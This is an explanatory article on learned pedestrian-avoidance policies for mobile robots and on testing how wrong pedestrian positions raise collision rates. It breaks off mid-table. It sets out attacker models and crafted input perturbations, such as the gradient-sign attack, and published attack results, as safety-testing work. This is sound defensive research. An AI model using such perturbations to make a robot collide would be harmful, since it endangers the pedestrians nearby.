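# Pedestrian collision avoidance by learned robot navigation policies when obstacle positions are wrong

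## How does a learned policy steer a robot among pedestrians?

Mobile robots deliver goods, clean floors and patrol buildings among pedestrians in hospitals, hotels, shopping centres and airports. Pedestrian collision avoidance software sets a robot's speed and direction from moment to moment so that it reaches its goal without touching anyone. Engineers used to write the rules by hand. Since 2016, many researchers have instead used a learned policy, which is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to map the robot's observations to a motion command.

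Many of these policies take each pedestrian's position as an input. That position is usually exact in the simulations where researchers train and score the policies. A real robot has to estimate it, and sensor noise, a half-hidden person or a deliberate attack can make the estimate wrong. The position error is the difference between a pedestrian's true position and the position given to the policy.

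### One control step

For example, a robot drives east at 1 m/s towards a goal 8 m away. A pedestrian 3 m ahead and 3.7 m to the right walks north at 1 m/s across the robot's path. We model each as a disc of radius 0.3 m. If neither changes course, their centres come within 0.50 m of each other after a little over three seconds. That is less than the sum of their radii, 0.6 m, so they collide.

Everett, Chen and How (2018), in *Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a real robot that detects and tracks pedestrians with a 2D lidar and three cameras. The lidar measures distances by sweeping a laser through a horizontal plane. Software groups neighbouring laser returns into clusters and tracks them over time to estimate their positions and velocities. A classifier uses the camera images to label the clusters that are people.

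The software uses these estimates to assemble the observation, the list of numbers that the policy receives at each step. Four numbers give the robot's distance to the goal, preferred speed, heading and radius. Seven more describe each pedestrian with two coordinates relative to the robot, two velocity components, a radius, the distance to the robot and the sum of the pedestrian's and robot's radii. For the pedestrian in the example, these seven numbers are 3, −3.7, 0, 1, 0.3, 4.76 and 0.6. From the full list, the network computes a probability for each of 11 commands, which combine a speed (full, half or zero) with a heading change of at most 30 degrees. The robot executes the most probable command, and the cycle starts again. One pass through the network takes about half a millisecond on a desktop processor.

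If the tracker places the pedestrian 20 cm too far south, two of the seven numbers change: the second coordinate becomes −3.9 and the distance becomes 4.92. If the pedestrian were really there, the robot could drive straight on and pass with about 4 cm to spare. The observation therefore no longer indicates a collision, even though the robot will still collide with the pedestrian if it drives straight on.

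### Velocity obstacles and ORCA

The older, geometric way to choose a command starts from the velocity obstacle. This is the set of all robot velocities that lead to a collision if the pedestrian keeps walking as now. To find it, shrink the robot to a point and grow the pedestrian's disc to the sum of the radii. A robot velocity **v** belongs to the set if, at some future time t,

‖**p** − (**v** − **v**ₚ)t‖ < r + rₚ,

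where **p** is the pedestrian's position relative to the robot, **v**ₚ the pedestrian's velocity, and r and rₚ the two radii. In the example, driving east at 1 m/s lies inside the set for the true position and outside it for the false one.

When two agents both follow this rule, each swerves far enough to avoid the collision on its own, then finds the straight route free again and swings back. For each pair of agents, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) computes the smallest change in relative velocity that takes them out of the velocity obstacle, and each agent makes half of that change. Each neighbour therefore rules out a half-plane of velocities, and the agent picks the remaining velocity closest to the one it would choose with no neighbours.

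ORCA is fast and needs no training, but Fan, Long and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that it assumes perfect sensing of every neighbour's position, velocity and shape, and that its parameters need careful tuning for each setting. ORCA's selection rule makes the sensing problem worse because the closest permitted velocity is often on the edge of the forbidden set, where a position error of a few centimetres can cause contact.

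### Learning from reward

A learned policy learns its behaviour by trial and error in a simulator. The state describes where everyone is at one moment, how they are moving and where the goal is. The action is the robot's motion command. After each action, the simulator returns a single number called the reward. An episode is one attempt to cross the crowd, and it ends when the robot reaches its goal, hits someone or runs out of time. Over thousands of episodes, training adjusts the network so that actions that brought more reward than predicted become more likely.

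Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a reward that became the usual one in this field. Zhou, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance*, were still using its standard form nine years later. With d for the gap between the robot and the nearest person, it gives

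- +1 for reaching the goal,
- −0.25 for a collision (d < 0),
- −0.1 + d/2 for passing closer than 0.2 m,
- 0 at every other step.

A pass at 10 cm therefore costs 0.05, and the penalty fades to nothing at 20 cm. (The 2016 paper prints a minus sign before d/2, which would make the penalty grow with distance; the later papers have the plus.)

Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, shrinks each reward according to how far off it is, so a policy gains by arriving early. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, set γ to 0.9. For a robot with a preferred speed of 1 m/s, a goal that it reaches after ten seconds is then worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, at the start. The value V(s) of a state is the discounted sum of rewards to expect from there on. The Q-value is the same sum for a state and one particular action,

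Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·V(s′),

averaged over the states s′ that may come next. If a network's Q-values were correct, taking the action with the highest one would be the best possible policy. With a wrong pedestrian position in the input, though, even a perfect network computes Q-values for a situation that does not exist.

The constants in this reward do not define an acceptable level of risk. Nobody derived the −0.25 collision penalty from a safety requirement, and Everett, Chen and How (2019), in *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, left its tuning to future work. If a robot could only push on, for a goal worth 0.35, or stand still forever, for 0, pushing on would have the higher expected reward as long as the chance of a collision was below 58 per cent. Real choices are seldom this stark, because a short wait usually clears the way, and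 trained policies collide far less often than 58 per cent of the time.

### From CADRL to current policies

Chen and colleagues introduced CADRL (collision avoidance with deep reinforcement learning) in 2016. Its network estimates the value of a two-agent state. They trained it first on 500 trajectories generated by ORCA and then on 1,000 episodes in which simulated agents navigated around one another. To choose a command, CADRL scores 35 candidate velocities. For each, it projects the robot and the pedestrian one second ahead, assuming the pedestrian keeps the average velocity of the last half second, and adds the immediate reward to the value of the projected state. When there are several pedestrians, it scores each candidate against every pedestrian and keeps the lowest score. On the harder test cases, CADRL lost at least 26 per cent less time to detours than ORCA did. A position error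 affects both the network's input and the geometric check that computes the immediate reward.

GA3C-CADRL, the policy on the robot described above, drops the one-second projection and outputs action probabilities directly. It can also handle any number of pedestrians, because a recurrent network (an LSTM) processes the data on each pedestrian in turn, ending with the nearest, and compresses it all into a fixed-length vector.

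SARL, published in 2018 by Chen and colleagues, a different group, replaces that reading order with attention. The network computes a weight for each pedestrian, because the nearest one is not always the most important. Someone farther away on a converging course gets a higher weight than someone close by who is walking away. The network computes these weights from the same position and velocity estimates it uses for everything else, so a position error can also change which pedestrian gets the most weight.

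Later policies add graph networks and transformers to represent how people influence one another over time, and many output continuous velocities instead of choosing from a short list. Zhou and colleagues add a reward for smooth paths. Other work reduces the information the policy needs. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses CADRL only as a "privileged expert", a teacher with access to every agent's state, and trains policies that use only local observations and messages from other agents.

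The early developers knew that exact positions were a simplifying assumption. Everett and colleagues report that the version of CADRL that drove their group's earlier robot was trained with noise added to the positions. It performed slightly worse in simulation than a version trained without noise, but better on the physical robot.

### Lists of people or raw sensor data

All the policies in that line are state-based, which means they take as input a list of pedestrian states prepared by other software. A raw-sensor policy uses laser distances or camera images directly, without a separate detector or tracker. One example is CrowdSteer, which Liang, Patel and colleagues presented in *Realtime Collision Avoidance for Mobile Robots in Dense Crowds* (2020). Its network receives three consecutive frames each of 512 laser distances of up to 4 m and a 150-by-120-pixel depth image, along with the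 goal and the robot's current velocity. It outputs a forward speed of up to 1 m/s and a turning rate.

Researchers disagree about which design copes better with imperfect sensing. Fan and colleagues, who built a laser-only policy, argue that the chain of segmentation, recognition and tracking makes a state-based system more fragile. Everett and colleagues answer that a rubbish bin and a person standing still can look alike in a laser scan, though only the person may start walking. The state list is also much smaller than an image. Four pedestrians take 32 numbers in the format above, while a modest colour image takes 518,400. The smaller input speeds up training and lets engineers trace a bad command back to the module that caused it.

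Liu, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Structured Graph Network for Constrained Robot Crowd Navigation with Low Fidelity Simulation*, combined detected states for people with a computed point cloud for walls and furniture. Their policy collided in 15 per cent of 500 simulated runs, compared with 27 per cent for a policy that used a raw point cloud. They attributed the difference largely to their policy learning faster with the same training budget, so the result does not show which design handles measurement errors better.

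In a state-based policy, a position error is an offset of some number of centimetres in a pedestrian's coordinates, and the network has no other evidence of where the person is. A raw-sensor policy takes in distances or pixels, so the errors are in those readings, and any estimate the network forms of the pedestrian's position is spread over its internal activations. A tester can shift a pedestrian by exactly 20 cm in a state-based policy's input, but running the same test on a raw-sensor policy requires working out what the lidar would have measured if the pedestrian had been in the shifted position.

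### Inside a crowd simulator

Policies are trained in simulation because training involves so many collisions. Fan and colleagues estimate that a sophisticated policy needs billions of them. The simulator can be simple. In the one Chen and colleagues wrote for SARL, the people and the robot are discs on an empty plane. The people start at random points on a circle of 4 m radius and head for the opposite side, steered by ORCA with randomly varied parameters. The robot can move in any direction and reaches its commanded velocity instantly. Training took 10,000 episodes, or about ten hours on a desktop processor.

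Positions in the simulator are exact. When SARL compares candidate actions during training, it also looks up the pedestrians' true next positions in the simulator, whereas CADRL had to project them. A robot in a real corridor would need a prediction model to estimate those next positions.

The script that moves the simulated pedestrians matters as much as the policy under test. Chen and colleagues ran 500 test cases in which the pedestrians reacted to the robot and 500 in which they ignored it, though real pedestrians follow neither script. ORCA reached the goal without contact in 99 per cent of the first set but only 43 per cent of the second, because the pedestrians no longer did their half of the avoiding. SARL's success rates were 99 and 100 per cent. Liu and colleagues made 80 per cent of their pedestrians ignore the robot, because a policy trained only among people who always yield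 can learn to barge through.

### Freezing, and why collision rate is not enough

A robot can avoid every collision by not moving. This can happen unintentionally in a dense crowd. If the software predicts where each person might walk and treats all of that space as closed, the predictions soon cover the floor and leave no path. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Learned policies are less prone to it but can still freeze. In one of SARL's test scenes, an LSTM-based policy slowed almost to a halt for four seconds in front of a group that SARL passed through. Liang and colleagues describe laser-only policies that stall or oscillate in dense crowds.

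Researchers report three rates across test episodes. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot reaches its goal without contact, and the collision rate is the share that end in contact. The timeout rate is the share in which the robot doesn't reach its goal within the time limit, which is 30 seconds for Zhou and colleagues.

Counting collisions but not agents that get stuck can reverse a ranking of policies. In scenes with eight agents, Everett and colleagues found a collision in 1.6 per cent of cases with the older, socially aware version of CADRL, half the 3.2 per cent rate with GA3C-CADRL. But the older policy also left agents stuck in 13.6 per cent of cases, against 1.0 per cent for GA3C-CADRL, so it failed more than three times as often overall.

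The trade-off matters for position error because the obvious remedy is to keep the robot farther from pedestrians. Allowing for an error of 20 cm in any direction enlarges a pedestrian's disc from a radius of 0.3 m to 0.5 m, and its area from 0.28 to 0.79 square metres. At one person per square metre, the lower end of what Liang and colleagues count as a high crowd density, the enlarged discs can cover about four fifths of the floor, without counting the robot's own width.

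## How are wrong positions put into a safety test?

To test how a policy handles position errors, a researcher changes the pedestrian coordinates the policy receives but leaves the simulated pedestrians where they are. The policy acts on the false coordinates, and the simulator checks for contact at the true ones. The result applies to a real robot only to the extent that the added errors resemble those that real sensors or attackers produce.

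A small position error can cause a collision. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian each have a radius of 0.3 m, and the robot plans to pass with a gap of 0.2 m, the distance at which the usual reward stops penalising it. Their centres should be 0.8 m apart at the closest point. If the pedestrian is actually 0.23 m closer to the robot than observed, the centres are only 0.57 m apart, less than the 0.6 m sum of the radii, so the two collide.

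Whether an error causes contact also depends on its direction. In this example, an error of 0.23 m causes contact only if its direction is within about 25 degrees of the line between the two centres. That would happen 14 per cent of the time if every direction were equally likely, but every time if someone could choose the direction to cause contact.

### Errors that arise without an attacker

A tracker can average away much of the measurement noise, which scatters position estimates around the true value, but not a bias, which is an offset that stays the same from one reading to the next. For example, if a camera points 3 degrees away from its assumed direction, the estimated position of a person 4 m away is off by 21 cm, always to the same side.

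Delay causes a position error that grows with walking speed. At 1.3 m/s, a pedestrian covers 0.26 m in 0.2 s, which is more than the gap in the example. In *Autonomous Navigation in Dynamic Human Environments*, Plozza, Marty and colleagues (2024) timed the detection and tracking software on a walking robot's onboard computer. Their slowest setting took 187 ms on average and 233 ms at worst, during which the same pedestrian would walk 0.24 m and 0.30 m. A setting that skips most of the laser points took about 40 ms, or 0.05 m of walking. A tracker can compensate by moving its estimate forward along the person's estimated velocity, but this correction fails when the person stops or turns.

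Occlusion, when something hides part of a person, can cause much larger errors. The system in *Towards Robust Perception for Assistive Robotics* (2024) finds a person in the camera image and picks the lidar points that should belong to that person. During an occlusion, it can pick points from something else, and the person's estimated position jumps there.

A test that only shifts obstacle coordinates cannot reproduce a missed detection, where the observation has no entry for a person, and such misses can be the main cause of danger. In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, Taiwo and Ekechi (2026) ran a standard detector on real pedestrian video and placed simulated, stationary robots in the scene, each with a rule to stop when a person came within 0.5 m. In one scene the detector found 43 per cent of the people, and the rule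 failed to trigger in 56.7 per cent of the dangerous moments. Missing estimates accounted for 33.0 of those percentage points and inaccurate estimates for the other 23.7. In a second scene the detector found only 26 per cent of the people, and missing estimates accounted for an even larger share of the failures. The cameras were fixed high above the ground, a view the detector was not trained for, so these rates do not carry over to a camera on a robot.

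Detectors also report people who are not there. In *Socially Aware Motion Planning for Service Robots Using LiDAR and RGB-D Camera* (2024), reflection noise made a lidar detector report two people where one was standing. The robot may then brake or swerve to avoid the false detection, which delays it and can take it closer to a real person.

Finally, a tracker can confuse two people who pass close to each other and swap their tracks. Both positions in the observation may then be correct while the velocities are wrong, because the tracker estimates velocity from successive positions. It can briefly give a person walking towards the robot the velocity of someone walking away. Plozza and colleagues counted 45 to 47 identity switches in a run of 2 minutes 24 seconds, about one every three seconds, when three people kept leaving and re-entering the lidar's field of view. They counted 6 to 11 in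 a slightly longer run in which the people stayed in view.

Even without a swap, position noise causes velocity errors. If the estimate is 5 cm too far left in one frame and 5 cm too far right in the next, 0.1 s later, the raw velocity is wrong by 1 m/s. A filter reduces this error but responds more slowly to real changes in the person's speed. *NavG* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists wrong velocities, missed pedestrians and objects mistaken for people among the perception errors that make navigation less safe.

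### How large are the errors on current robots?

Few studies check a robot's estimates of pedestrian positions against an independent reference. Plozza and colleagues used motion capture while three people walked around the robot in a 4 m by 4 m area. *Towards Robust Perception for Assistive Robotics* also used motion capture as its reference. *A Hybrid Multi-Goal Path Planning Framework for Powered Wheelchairs in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports tape-measure checks at known points, and Taiwo and Ekechi compared their estimates with positions marked by hand in the video.

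| Study | Sensors | Horizontal position error |
|---|---|---|
| *A Hybrid Multi-Goal Path Planning Framework for Powered Wheelchairs in Dynamic Environments* | Two colour-and-depth cameras on a wheelchair | Mostly within 0.10 m, at most about 0.18 m |
| Plozza and colleagues | 2D lidar on a walking robot | Mean 0.13 m with the robot still, 0.17–0.18 m with it moving |
| Taiwo and Ekechi | One fixed colour camera | Root-mean-square 0.51–0.59 m with the best method, 1.39–1.72 m with the worst |
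| *Towards Robust Perception for Assistive Robotics* | Camera combined with lidar | Mean about 0.8–1 m |

The two lowest figures leave some errors out. Plozza and colleagues matched an estimate to a person only if the two were within 0.75 m of each other. They counted anything farther off as one missed person and one false person, and left it out of the mean. In the hardest run, when their tracker needed ten matching scans to start a new track, it missed 14 per cent of the people it should have reported. With five scans and a slightly lower confidence threshold, it missed 7 per cent, but the number of false people rose from 292 to 762. Five scans take a quarter of a second, and until then the observation does not include a person who has just stepped out from behind a wall. The tape-measure checks on the wheelchair do not show how far the estimate lags behind a walking person.

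Errors from a single camera are also larger in depth than sideways. In Taiwo and Ekechi's scenes, the sideways error was 0.20 to 0.26 m across the methods they used, while the depth error was 0.44 to 1.71 m, including a bias of 0.12 to 0.69 m. A test that applies the same error bound in both directions therefore misrepresents these errors.

The errors grow when software projects the estimates into the future, as CADRL does when it scores candidate velocities. In one scene, the best of Taiwo and Ekechi's predictors was off by 0.64 m when predicting 0.4 s ahead and by 1.46 m at 2 s. Extending the hand-marked positions in a straight line gave errors of 0.05 m and 0.39 m, so most of the prediction error came from inaccurate measurements of people's positions rather than from their unpredictability.

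These measurements suggest that position errors of 0.1 to 0.2 m are typical for a lidar or depth camera at close range. Tests for a robot that relies on a single camera should use errors of 0.5 m or more.

### What an attacker can reach

An attacker may also falsify positions. *Robust motion planning for mobile robots under attacks against obstacle localization* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) covers attackers with one of three capabilities. The attacker may interfere with the robot's own sensors, so that the robot misjudges where obstacles are. If robots share their positions over a network, the attacker may alter the messages in transit. Or the attacker may take over another robot and make it report a false position for itself.

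Pedestrians do not broadcast their positions, so false messages can affect how a robot treats them only if the robot relies on detections from other robots or from cameras in the building. Its own sensors and detection software are more direct targets. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes attacks that hide objects from a camera-based detector and attacks on trackers in which false input in a few frames causes a lasting tracking failure.

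Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network, including its weights, and can calculate how each input affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Of the 29 attacks on camera-based perception that Li and colleagues tabulate, 20 are white-box. White-box access makes sense in a safety test because the developer already has the weights, and withstanding a better-informed attacker is stronger evidence that a policy is safe. However, the resulting collision rate may be higher than an outsider could cause.

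An attacker model also needs limits on what the attacker can do. Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot reach the robot's control software and that every robot knows its own position accurately. Their attacks falsify obstacle positions but leave velocities correct. Leaving velocities correct is hard to justify, since an attacker who can change the position in a message could probably change the velocity too.

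In the tests, a disturbance attack adds a random value to each obstacle's position, and a replacement attack replaces the position with a random value. Both attacks draw these values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If each coordinate gets its own draw, in metres, 97 per cent of the disturbances are larger than 0.23 m and half are larger than 1.18 m. These errors are several times as large as those of the lidar tracker above.

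The replacement attack discards an obstacle's true position and substitutes a false one, usually near the origin of the coordinate system. In the simulator where Wu and colleagues trained their policy, each obstacle heads for the point opposite its start, across the origin. In such a scene, the attack fills the middle with false obstacles and hides where the real ones are.

Despite their name, both attacks are random error, because the values do not depend on the policy. The results therefore do not show how the policy would perform under a smaller error chosen to mislead it.

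### The ε-ball

To compare policies fairly, a test needs a limit on how far it may move a pedestrian. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define that limit as an ε-ball, the set of all observations within a given distance of the true one. With **s**₀ for the true observation and **ε** for a list of limits, one for each number in the observation, the ball is

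B(**s**₀, **ε**) = { **s** : ‖(**s** − **s**₀) ⊘ **ε**‖ₚ ≤ 1 },

where ⊘ means dividing element by element. If a limit is zero, that number cannot change. The subscript p sets the ball's shape. With p = 2 and equal limits for a pedestrian's two coordinates, the ball is a disc. Everett and colleagues use p = ∞, which allows each coordinate to change by up to ε independently of the other and makes the ball a square with sides of length 2ε. They set every limit to zero except those for the other agent's two position coordinates.

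Their largest crafted error is bounded by 0.23 m per coordinate. Both coordinates can be wrong at once, so the pedestrian can be displaced by up to 0.23 × √2, or about 0.33 m, at a corner of the square. In the example at the start of this section, moving the pedestrian that far towards the robot would leave the centres 0.47 m apart, compared with 0.57 m for a displacement of 0.23 m. A published bound therefore doesn't give the largest possible displacement unless the study also states the shape of the ball, the set of allowed errors.

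Sensor noise often has no firm upper limit. Everett and colleagues suggest that, for a sensor with normally distributed errors, a bound of two standard deviations covers the error with 95 per cent confidence. That figure is for one coordinate at one moment, and both coordinates are within the bound about 91 per cent of the time. If errors were independent from step to step, both would stay within it throughout a 40-step episode only about 2 per cent of the time. A result that holds for every error within the bound may therefore not cover at least one step in almost every episode.

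### Random and crafted error

For random error, Everett and colleagues draw each coordinate of the false position from a uniform distribution centred on the true coordinate. For crafted error, their worst-case attacker searches the ball of allowed positions for one that makes the policy take the action with the lowest Q-value in the true situation.

Finding such a position exactly can take a lot of computation, and there may be none within the ball. Everett and colleagues therefore approximate it with the fast gradient sign method with a target action. The target a⁻ is the action that the network rates worst at the true observation,

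a⁻ = argminₐ Q(**s**₀, a).

The method converts the Q-values of all the actions into positive numbers that add up to 1, using the softmax function, and defines a loss that falls as the target's share rises:

L(**s**) = −log [ exp Q(**s**, a⁻) / Σₐ exp Q(**s**, a) ].

The gradient of this loss gives the rate at which it changes with each coordinate. The method moves each coordinate by the full amount allowed, in the direction that lowers the loss:

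**ŝ** = **s**₀ − **ε** ⊙ sign(∇L(**s**₀)),

where ⊙ means multiplying element by element. For example, suppose a pedestrian is at (3, −3.7) relative to the robot, the gradient for those two coordinates is (0.4, −1.7) and ε is 0.23 m. The signs are +1 and −1, so the method subtracts 0.23 from the first coordinate and adds 0.23 to the second. The policy receives (2.77, −3.47). The method ignores the sizes of the two gradient components, so unless one of them is exactly zero, the false position is always at a corner of the square.

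Crafted and random errors with the same bound can differ in size as well as direction. With a bound of 0.23 m, a uniform random error has an average magnitude of only 0.115 m per coordinate, whereas the crafted error is 0.23 m in both. If the crafted error causes more collisions, part of the difference may come from its size and only part from its direction. Testing errors of 0.23 m in each coordinate with randomly chosen signs would separate the two effects.

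### Why passing a weak attack proves little

The gradient sign method is quick because it calculates the slope of the network's loss only at the true position and assumes that the slope stays the same across the whole ball. The slope can change sharply within 20 cm, so the most harmful position may be at another corner or somewhere inside the square. The attack can also make the target action look better without making it the top choice, in which case the robot's action doesn't change.

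Even when the attack works as intended, it may not cause a collision, because the action with the lowest Q-value could be a sharp turn away from the goal. Each false position is also chosen for a single step, although a collision usually takes several. An attacker who planned ahead might wait to mislead the robot until it no longer had room to swerve.

Everett and colleagues mention two alternatives for generating the false positions. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps within the ball, recalculating the slope after each one. Zeroth-order optimisation estimates the slope from the network's outputs, so it needs no access to the weights. Everett and colleagues note that many defences for neural networks do well in experiments but then fail against more sophisticated attacks. A common reason is that the defence makes the slope uninformative without removing the harmful inputs.

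With one pedestrian, a tester has little reason to rely on a weak attack, because they can check every position on a fine grid. A square with ε = 0.23 m contains 2,209 points on a 1 cm grid. Everett and colleagues report 0.3 milliseconds for one pass through their network, so checking all the points takes about two thirds of a second per step, which is too slow for driving but fast enough for testing. With four pedestrians there are about 24 trillion combinations, so a tester has to search selectively and can no longer rule out a harmful combination.

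### Searching for likely failures

Crafted errors show which failures are possible when the error stays within a set size, but not how likely those failures are. For ordinary sensor noise, it may be more useful to find the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) presents a method that uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure, and demonstrates it on an aircraft collision avoidance system.

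*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extends the method to cars. In the crosswalk scenario of *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), a car approaches while one or more pedestrians try to cross. At every time step, the search algorithm chooses each pedestrian's acceleration and the noise to add to the car's observation of that pedestrian's position and velocity. The simulator then advances the scene, and the car's driving software reacts to the noisy observation.

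The search algorithm has its own reward, which favours collisions that need only ordinary events. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) gives the penalties for one version of a crosswalk test. A run that ends without a collision receives a penalty of 100,000 plus 10,000 times the final distance between car and pedestrian, which steers early attempts towards near misses. Each step also adds a penalty that rises with the Mahalanobis distance between the chosen events and their average, which for a single quantity is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If a sensor's position noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, an error of 0.3 m has a distance of 3, so the search will use it only if smaller errors don't lead to a collision.

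The method can therefore find sequences that a single-step attack would miss, such as a small position error that stays in the same direction for two seconds while the pedestrian speeds up slightly. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a search based on deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than a tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur. Lee also describes a differential version that looks for cases where one system fails and another does not. It could show whether a defence against position error creates new failures.

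Adaptive stress testing finds examples of failures but does not give a collision rate. Its ranking of failures is only as good as the assumed probabilities. If the noise model treats errors at successive steps as independent, it gives a steady bias an extremely low probability, even though a misaligned camera produces one constantly. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* calls for more realistic sensor and pedestrian models and a tighter definition of the events that count. In the 2019 crosswalk scenario, a conventional car-following rule drove the car, so the results do not show how a learned policy would perform in a crowd.

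### A sound test protocol

A test should run the same scenes with and without position error. Everyone's starting position, goal, size and walking behaviour should stay the same in both runs, so that any difference in outcome comes from the error. Wu and colleagues used 10 sets of 1,500 test cases, with 1 to 14 obstacles, and began each attack at the fifth time step. They ran every set without an attack, under the disturbance attack and under the replacement attack, then repeated all three with their defence switched on. Testing the defence without an attack shows how much the defence itself worsens the robot's performance.

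The test should vary the position error from zero to well beyond what the robot's sensors produce. Testing a single large error can show that the policy fails, but not whether it starts failing at 10 cm or only at a metre. Everett and colleagues varied the maximum error up to 0.23 m for crafted error and 0.5 m for uniform noise.

The kind of error matters as well as its size. Independent noise partly cancels out over a few steps, whereas a bias pushes the robot the same way throughout an encounter. A tester can also delay the observation, delete a pedestrian for half a second or swap two velocities. Adding noise before the tracker gives more realistic errors, and velocities that match them, than adding it directly to the policy's input. Noise added to the input jumps from step to step, while a real tracker's output is smoother and may be wrong in the same direction for many steps. Testers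 could also alternate between sources of pedestrian positions, as Zhang and colleagues did when training their policy. They used four sources, only one of which was the exact positions from the simulator.

The simulator must calculate collisions and distances from the true positions. If it used the false ones, the robot could drive through a pedestrian and the test would record no collision.

Position error can also delay a robot or stop it from arriving. Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, added one false obstacle to the map of a simulated robot that used conventional path planning, and its journeys took 36 per cent longer on average. Reports should therefore include travel times as well as collisions and timeouts. Studies usually average travel time over successful episodes only, so if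 position error makes the hardest scenes end in collisions, those scenes drop out of the average and the robot can seem faster with the error than without it.

Taiwo and Ekechi recommend reporting both missed dangers and needless stops, along with the share of missed dangers caused by missing position estimates. One of their stopping rules, which considers how far to the side a person is but not how far ahead, shows why both kinds of mistake matter. Given exact positions, it never missed a danger, but only 5.6 to 31.9 per cent of its stops were necessary. Taiwo and Ekechi also advise running the same decision rule on exact positions to separate the rule's own faults from those of the sensors.

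Recording the smallest true gap between the robot and a pedestrian in each episode is also useful, because the safety margin can shrink without changing the collision rate. For example, a policy might have no collisions with or without a 10 cm position error, even though the error reduces its median smallest gap from 20 cm to 8 cm.

### How many episodes are enough?

A measured collision rate is only an estimate of the rate that an unlimited number of episodes would give. If k of n independent episodes end in a collision, the estimate is p = k/n, and an approximate 95 per cent interval is

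p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 15 collisions in 500 episodes, the estimated collision rate is 3 per cent, and the normal approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 4.5 per cent. This approximation is inaccurate when there are few collisions. For 2 collisions in 500 episodes, it gives a lower limit below zero, while an exact binomial calculation gives an interval of about 0.05 to 1.4 per cent.

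When a test records no collisions, the approximate formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the policy is certain to be safe. If the true collision rate is p, the chance of n episodes in a row without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives an upper limit of approximately 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A test of 500 episodes without a collision is therefore still compatible with a collision rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, or one in 167 episodes. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 at the same confidence level would take about 30,000 episodes without a collision.

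Sample sizes vary widely. Wu and colleagues ran 15,000 cases per condition, enough to estimate a collision rate of 5 per cent to within about 0.35 percentage points. Everett and colleagues plot averages of 100 trials across five random seeds. If 100 trials produced no collisions, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

Running the same scenes with exact positions and with position error makes better use of a limited number of episodes. Suppose a policy collides in 10 of 500 scenes with exact positions and in 20 of 500 with position error. If the two sets of scenes were different, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. If the scenes were the same and 8 of them ended in a collision either way, the error would have added 12 collisions and removed 2. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1.3 per cent of the time.

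All these calculations assume independent episodes. Twenty runs of one scene with different noise provide less information than twenty different scenes, and successive video frames are barely independent. Taiwo and Ekechi therefore calculated their intervals by resampling whole 10-second blocks of video.

The interval also covers only random variation within the chosen scenes and errors. If the simulated pedestrians are unrealistic, running more episodes narrows the interval but doesn't correct the resulting bias in the estimated collision rate. For crafted errors, the measured rate is the chance of a collision during an attack and doesn't measure how often attacks will occur.

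## How much do position errors raise the collision rate?

Large random position errors raise the collision rate many times over. In the largest test of this, Wu and colleagues found that a learned policy collided in 4.5 per cent of simulated runs when it had exact obstacle positions. When they falsified the positions, it collided in 38.1 or 54.7 per cent of runs, depending on the method. The errors were mostly around a metre or more. There is less evidence on errors of 10 or 20 cm, which are typical of a lidar or depth camera at close range.

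### Random errors of about a metre

Like CADRL, the policy that Wu and colleagues tested scores a list of candidate velocities and picks the best. An LSTM processes the obstacles in order of how critical a collision with each would be. The robot has a preferred speed of 1 m/s and a safety radius of 0.3 m. Each time step lasts 0.25 s, so an attack that begins at the fifth step comes about one second into a run of about eight seconds.

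The obstacles are simulated agents, which the paper treats mainly as other robots, so the scenes include no model of human behaviour. The test measures how false obstacle positions affect a policy of the kind used among pedestrians. Each condition covers 15,000 cases.

| Positions given to the policy | Success | Collision | Timeout | Mean time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 95.4% | 4.5% | 1 case | 7.78 s |
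| Disturbance attack | 61.9% | 38.1% | None | 7.86 s |
| Replacement attack | 45.3% | 54.7% | None | 8.04 s |

The disturbance attack added about 34 collisions per 100 runs and the replacement attack about 50.

During the attacks, the robot kept driving, using false information, until it reached the goal or hit something, instead of freezing. Successful runs took hardly any longer than runs without an attack, so an operator looking only at travel times would have seen almost nothing wrong.

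The replacement attack did more harm, probably because a replaced position contains no information about where the obstacle is. Disturbed positions are still centred on the true one, so a policy that averaged several steps could partly recover it, but this policy uses only the current positions.

Wu and colleagues also show one three-drone example of each attack in Gazebo, a simulator with more realistic physics. Under the disturbance attack, the policy-controlled drone hit another drone and fell. Under the replacement attack, the drones' rotors disturbed one another and all three lost stability.

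### More obstacles, more collisions

Wu and colleagues divided the cases into five equal groups by number of obstacles. The table gives each group's success rate. Nearly all the unsuccessful runs ended in a collision.

| Obstacles | Exact positions | Disturbance attack | Replacement attack |
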